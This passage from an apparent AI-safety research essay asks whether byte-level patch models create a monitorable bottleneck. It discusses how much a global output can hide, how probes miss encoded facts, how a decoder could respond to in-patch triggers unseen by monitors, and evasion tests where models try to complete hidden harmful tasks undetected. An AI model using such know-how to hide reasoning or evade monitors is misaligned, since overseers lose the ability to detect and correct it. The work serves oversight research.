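If a developer builds a byte model with the strict wiring, information from earlier patches can reach the decoder only through the global output for the current patch, so an overseer knows where to look for it. The wiring doesn't guarantee the other two premises of the argument for a monitor, that a monitor can read the output and that any behaviour worth catching depends on information from earlier patches. The output can be wide enough to hold most of the earlier text, it need not take a readable form, and the decoder can do some things without it.

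### How much the global output can hold

MEGABYTE's arXiv model is a convenient example if we leave out its cross-patch attention, which would create a bypass. Yu and colleagues list the width of its global model as 2,048, and we can confirm from the parameter count that this is the width of a whole patch. A transformer with L layers of width D has about 12LD² parameters, so 14 layers of width 2,048 have about 705 million, close to the 758 million in the paper. If each of the eight bytes in a patch contributed 2,048 numbers, the width would be 16,384 and the global model would have about 45 billion parameters.

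The output consists of 2,048 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can hold 32,768 bits. That is 512 times the capacity of the eight-byte patch it helps to predict, which contains at most 64 bits. The decoder needs probabilities for those bytes, which can take more than 64 bits to describe, but the output still has far more room than a short prediction seems to need.

A language model's bits per byte is also the rate at which it can compress text, so at the trained model's rate of 0.687, the whole context of 8,192 bytes would take only about 5,600 bits. One global output can hold almost six times that much, though it could hold only half of the context as plain text, which takes 65,536 bits. Even the first slice of the output, the only part that can affect the first byte of the patch, has 4,096 bits, enough for about 6,000 bytes of compressed text.

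The cut therefore fixes where information crosses but doesn't force the global model to summarize. A monitor can't assume that everything in the global model's output matters for the next eight bytes.

### Why the usable capacity is smaller

To recover text compressed at that rate, the decoder would need to predict as well as the whole model does, which it can't. Experiments on packing text into single vectors give a better idea of how much a network can recover from one. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept the language model's weights fixed and put a separate adjustable vector in front of each text. They adjusted each vector, in up to 5,000 steps, until the model could reproduce the text from it. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens this way with at least 99 percent accuracy.

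The number of tokens overstates how much information the vector holds, because a language model can predict much of an ordinary text without it. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. The table gives their results for old books.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Nominal capacity | Measured capacity | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
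| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 32,768 bits | 793 bits | 2.4% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 2,048 | 32,768 bits | 1,600 bits | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 32,768 bits | 2,120 bits | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 65,536 bits | 4,866 bits | 7.4% |

The first three models have vectors as wide as MEGABYTE's global output. For Llama 3.2 1B, the limit was similar for recent fan fiction (2,214 bits) and random words (2,265 bits), so it depends little on the kind of text. If MEGABYTE's output had a usable capacity of 2,120 bits, it could hold about 3,100 bytes of text in compressed form, or 38 percent of the context. That capacity would still be 33 times the size of the next patch.

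The global model's output could carry less or more than this comparison suggests. The model has to compute that output in a single pass, and according to Kuratov and colleagues, encoders that work this way rarely pack more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss. But MEGABYTE's decoder learns to use the global output during training, whereas the language models in the experiment had never learned to read packed vectors.

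How much information can be extracted from the vector also depends on the size of the network that reads it. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut language models down to their first few layers, briefly retrained them, and counted how many tokens each could reproduce perfectly from one vector. Qwen3 8B reproduced 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. A two-layer decoder like LOCAL64's can therefore probably extract much less than MEGABYTE's 18 layers. This limits what can affect the next patch, but the vector may contain information that the decoder is too small to use.

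A few errors can also ruin the recovery of tightly packed text. In one of Tarasov and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 1B got 99.0 percent of tokens right when given the correct earlier tokens at each step. It got 0.2 percent right when continuing from its own output, because the few errors fell on the first two tokens and corrupted everything after them.

Models that pass vectors between their parts therefore need some redundancy. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes a network that packs four tokens into a vector and unpacks them again. Training it only to reproduce the tokens gave what the paper calls an "exceptionally brittle" representation. The remedy was to corrupt the data at random during training and use 128 numbers for the four tokens, so that the network could store information more than once. *AURORA-LM* (2026) compares vectors of 128 to 1,024 numbers. All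 reproduced the text almost perfectly, but the wider ones withstood noise better. Redundancy reduces how much text a vector can hold, but it should help a monitor, because a fact stored in several places is harder to miss.

### Why a monitor might misread the output

The numbers in a global output mean only what the decoder makes of them. Suppose a developer multiplies each slice g of MEGABYTE's output by an invertible matrix M and replaces the matrix W, which prepares the slice for the decoder, with WM⁻¹. The decoder's input is then

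WM⁻¹(Mg) = Wg,

the same as before. Every prediction stays the same, although every number in the output may have changed. A monitor built for the original outputs would probably fail on the new ones, so an overseer needs a new monitor for each model and has to check it again after further training.

The usual monitor would be a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a fact from a vector. A probe can miss a fact that the decoder uses. For example, the output might store the answer to a yes-or-no question in two numbers of equal size, with matching signs for yes and opposite signs for no. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, a linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, learns to give both numbers a weight of zero. A decoder with several layers can compare the signs.

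A larger probe would find this fact, but if the output contains much of the earlier text, the probe could also compute facts from that text that the model never computed. The investigator would therefore have to change the relevant part of the output and check whether the decoder's predictions change.

The packing experiments also suggest that a monitor could not recognize a forbidden passage in a packed vector by comparing it with a stored example. Kuratov and colleagues packed the same 64-token texts several times from different random starting points. Vectors for the same text were often no more alike than vectors for different texts, and the straight line between two working vectors always contained some that gave errors. Tarasov and colleagues found a shared set of 256 directions that let vectors for 50 texts hold an average of 742 tokens each. With the same directions, vectors for 50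 new texts held an average of only nine tokens.

Global outputs should be more regular than this. The same global model computes all of them, so the same text always gives the same output, and training encourages similar outputs for similar texts. Experiments on byte models are needed to measure how much more regular they are.

Decoding a vector back into text may also miss some of the vector's effects. Tarasov and colleagues placed a packed vector before the text it encoded, so the model could still read the original. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 61.9 to 40.8 percent. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. Someone who decoded the vector would have found an accurate copy of the text and no sign of this effect.

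Blocking attention to the vector layer by layer traced the damage to the first several layers, where blocking it restored normal accuracy. Blocking it in the late layers made little difference, even though attention to the vector was strongest there. A monitor that checked only the layers with the strongest attention would therefore have missed the source of the damage.

A guaranteed bottleneck makes a bad monitor easier to detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether part of a model is interpretable by asking questions that a reader should be able to answer from it, and they stress that the experimenter must know the answer is there. A bottleneck makes this possible. If a random code appears early in the text and the decoder later reproduces its first byte at the start of a patch more often than chance would predict, information about that byte must have been in the global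 output, so a probe that can't find it there has failed. In a model with a bypass, the probe might find nothing because the information reached the decoder another way.

### What the local decoder can do alone

In the arXiv model that Yu and colleagues trained without cross-patch attention, the decoder has 350 million weights. A decoder confined to the current patch can still apply anything it learned in training and compute with the bytes in that patch. This ability casts doubt on the remaining premise, that any behaviour worth catching depends on earlier patches.

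Suppose a model is writing a C program and has to copy some text. The function "strcpy" does this without checking whether the text fits, which can create a security hole, while "strncpy" takes a limit on the length. After the letters "str", a decoder could prefer "cpy" to "ncpy" whatever the rest of the program contains. This preference would be in the decoder's weights, and a monitor might find nothing unusual in the global model's output.

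The decoder can do more by itself when patches are longer. The calculation "17*23=391" takes nine bytes, so in a sixteen-byte patch the decoder could read the problem and work out the answer. It could also respond to a trigger phrase that fits inside the patch. An overseer could see the phrase in the text, but a monitor that read only the global output could not detect it, because that output comes before the patch.

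Yu and colleagues' image experiments show how far a designer might increase patch size to give a monitor fewer outputs to read. They tried patches of 48, 192 and 768 bytes with equal processing time. The global model produced 4,096, 1,024 and 256 outputs per image respectively, and the scores were 3.178, 3.158 and 3.186 bits per byte. Going from 192 to 768 bytes cut the number of outputs to a quarter and raised the error by less than one percent. But with 768-byte patches, the decoder had to fill in 256 pixels from each output. These models probably included cross-patch attention, so a strictly confined decoder might have lost more.

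Kallini and colleagues note that the Byte Latent Transformer, whose patches vary in length, forms longer patches in predictable text. The decoder therefore does the most on its own in such text. If both the boundary model and the decoder had memorized a passage, generating it could require very few global outputs.

For text, though, designers have a reason to keep the decoder small. Yu and colleagues tested two models on old books with equal computation. The one with a 1.3-billion-parameter global model and a 218-million-parameter decoder scored 0.991 bits per byte, better than the 1.014 scored by the one with a 350-million-parameter global model and a 290-million-parameter decoder. A small decoder with short patches is also easier to audit separately. With eight-byte patches, a decoder confined to its patch reads at most seven bytes directly. An auditor could give it global outputs from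 many unrelated texts and look for behavior that persists across them.

With patches of four or eight bytes, the premise is close to true for the behaviours that worry overseers most. A model can't mislead a user about something earlier in a conversation or carry out a plan over many steps without information from earlier patches. It can still behave badly in ways that don't require that information, and an overseer has to look for those in the decoder.

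### What the guarantee is worth

The main benefit of a cut is complete coverage, because any fact from earlier text that reaches the decoder must be in the global output or the current patch.

The monitor would also have much less data to check. For a text of 8,192 bytes, MEGABYTE's global outputs contain 2.1 million numbers, while the states at every layer of the global model and the decoder contain about 180 million, or 86 times as many. During generation, each global output is ready before the first byte of its eight-byte patch, so the monitor could stop the model before any of those bytes appeared.

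An investigator can use the vector in some ways without interpreting it. For example, they can replace the global model's output for one patch with its output for the same text without a certain sentence, and any change in the predictions must be due to that sentence. Rerunning an ordinary model on the edited text also shows the sentence's effect, but the bottleneck lets the investigator isolate the effect on a single patch without altering anything else.

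A more ambitious argument comes from the debate over latent reasoning, in which a model feeds vectors back into itself instead of writing out its reasoning. When a model does write out its reasoning, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so further training on the answer can change the reasoning as a side effect and may make it less faithful. A latent reasoning model might compress a whole sentence into one vector, which could be easier to interpret by itself than several tokens that have lost their ordinary meaning and all influence one another. Using different weights for thinking and for writing might also help.

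Patch models already have this separation, because the global model and the decoder have different weights, but they fit the argument poorly in other ways. A patch of eight bytes is a word or two, and training rewards a global output for helping to predict those bytes, so there is little reason to expect each vector to hold one complete thought. Compression could also put several ideas into the same vector, making each harder to pick out. The packing experiments show that a vector can contain a whole passage and still be very hard to read.

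A plan may also appear late in the global model's output, because each output needs to contain only what the decoder needs next. A plan to mislead a user in the final paragraph could stay in the global model's internal states until then. A monitor at the output would still receive the information before the decoder could use it, but perhaps only eight bytes ahead.

### Whether an unreadable output counts as a bottleneck

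A bottleneck that people can't interpret doesn't reduce a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation between points that people can interpret. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the vectors in latent reasoning are not interpretable, and under that assumption the depth grows with every step.

Readability makes less difference to the depth of a patch model. Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer under their version of the measure:

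depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the width and S the number of positions, with both logarithms rounded up. For MEGABYTE's arXiv model, the global part is 14 × (44 + 10 + 17) = 994 and the decoder is 18 × (40 + 3 + 17) = 1,080. The longest opaque stretch is their total, 2,074, if people can't read the global output, and the decoder's 1,080, about half as much, if they can. In LOCAL64, a readable global output would shorten the longest stretch only from 28 layers to 26.

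DiffusionGemma's depth is much more sensitive, at either 28.6 or 1.1 times the matching Gemma model's, depending on whether the information between its passes is readable. The gap is this large because Engels and colleagues count up to 48 passes before the text is final. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the larger figure to about a third. In a patch model, information crosses the global output only once for each byte predicted.

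Engels and colleagues' work is still the best example of how to test whether a bottleneck is readable. They first showed that the model could work with only its most probable tokens between passes, then used 800 user prompts to check what those tokens were. They counted a token as explained if it matched or closely resembled a token within ten positions of it in the final text. Among tokens with a probability above 3 percent, more than 85 percent were explained, even in the first passes. When they kept the top eight tokens regardless of probability, many had no obvious meaning, especially in later passes, and they could not rule out that these carried hidden reasoning.

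A monitor could infer facts about DiffusionGemma's behaviour from its written reasoning and answers about as well as it could for Gemma 4. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma's long answers take many blocks, which it writes in order, like an ordinary language model.

An example with DiffusionGemma shows what a monitor can gain from the bottleneck itself. The model was asked to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In the passes examined, it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it. The intermediate states showed this step, which left no trace in the final text.

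Engels and colleagues warn that these results depend on DiffusionGemma's design and training and may not apply to other models. MEGABYTE allows only a partial version of their method. After multiplication by W, each slice of the global output has the same width as the entries in the decoder's byte table, and the model makes its predictions by comparing the decoder's final states with that table. An investigator could skip the decoder's 18 layers and compare the slices with the table directly to see which bytes they match best. But training doesn't require the slices to be interpretable this way, because the decoder can transform them first. Even a clear result would show only which bytes the global model predicts, not why it predicts them.

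A designer could instead force the output into a more readable form, for example by building it from a few word embeddings. Making the output very narrow is riskier. Sheffield and colleagues say a tight limit might encourage a model to pack as much as it can into each symbol, which could make hidden messages more likely, though they are unsure how strong this argument is.

### What companies could disclose

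Outsiders can check these questions for MEGABYTE because its design is public. For the strongest commercial models, they usually can't. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published in September by an AI safety research group, sets out what companies should make public:

- information about how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning, or hidden communication between copies of a model, with opaque serial depth as the suggested measure
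- evidence about how easy their models are to monitor, including tests in which a model tries to evade a monitor, with outside experts reviewing the full results about every six months
- a policy on architectures that could make monitoring harder, including how the company weighs performance against monitorability.

The proposal covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that a company uses only internally. Redwood Research suggests that, to protect trade secrets, outside evaluators could verify the depth figures by interviewing employees, as long as employees also had a way to report false claims.

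A patch model's depth would not show whether information between patches must pass through the global model. Redwood Research acknowledges a similar gap, since agents that share parts of their key-value caches could communicate covertly with little increase in depth. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A similar statement about a patch model could be true whether the model had a strict decoder or one that reads the whole text.

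A company would have to disclose more specific facts:

- whether the decoder's attention or recurrent state crosses patch boundaries
- whether the encoder's byte-level states reach the decoder
- how many global outputs the decoder can read
- how long patches are and what decides where they begin.

Accurate interview answers would settle whether all information between patches must pass through the global output. Interviews might not be enough to verify those answers, because a single overlooked connection breaks the guarantee. In the Byte Latent Transformer, even the choice of attention software changes how far back the decoder can read. An evaluator would need to inspect the code that runs in deployment, or at least hold the global outputs fixed and test whether earlier bytes still affect the predictions.

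Evasion tests could show whether a monitor can make use of the guaranteed bottleneck. Redwood Research describes tests in which a model has an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, and tries to complete the hidden task without a monitor noticing. The testers start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the instruction, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. With a patch model, they could run each test twice, once with a monitor that reads only the text and once with a monitor that also reads the global model's outputs. If the second monitor caught no more than the first, the bottleneck would add nothing to what the overseer could learn from the text.
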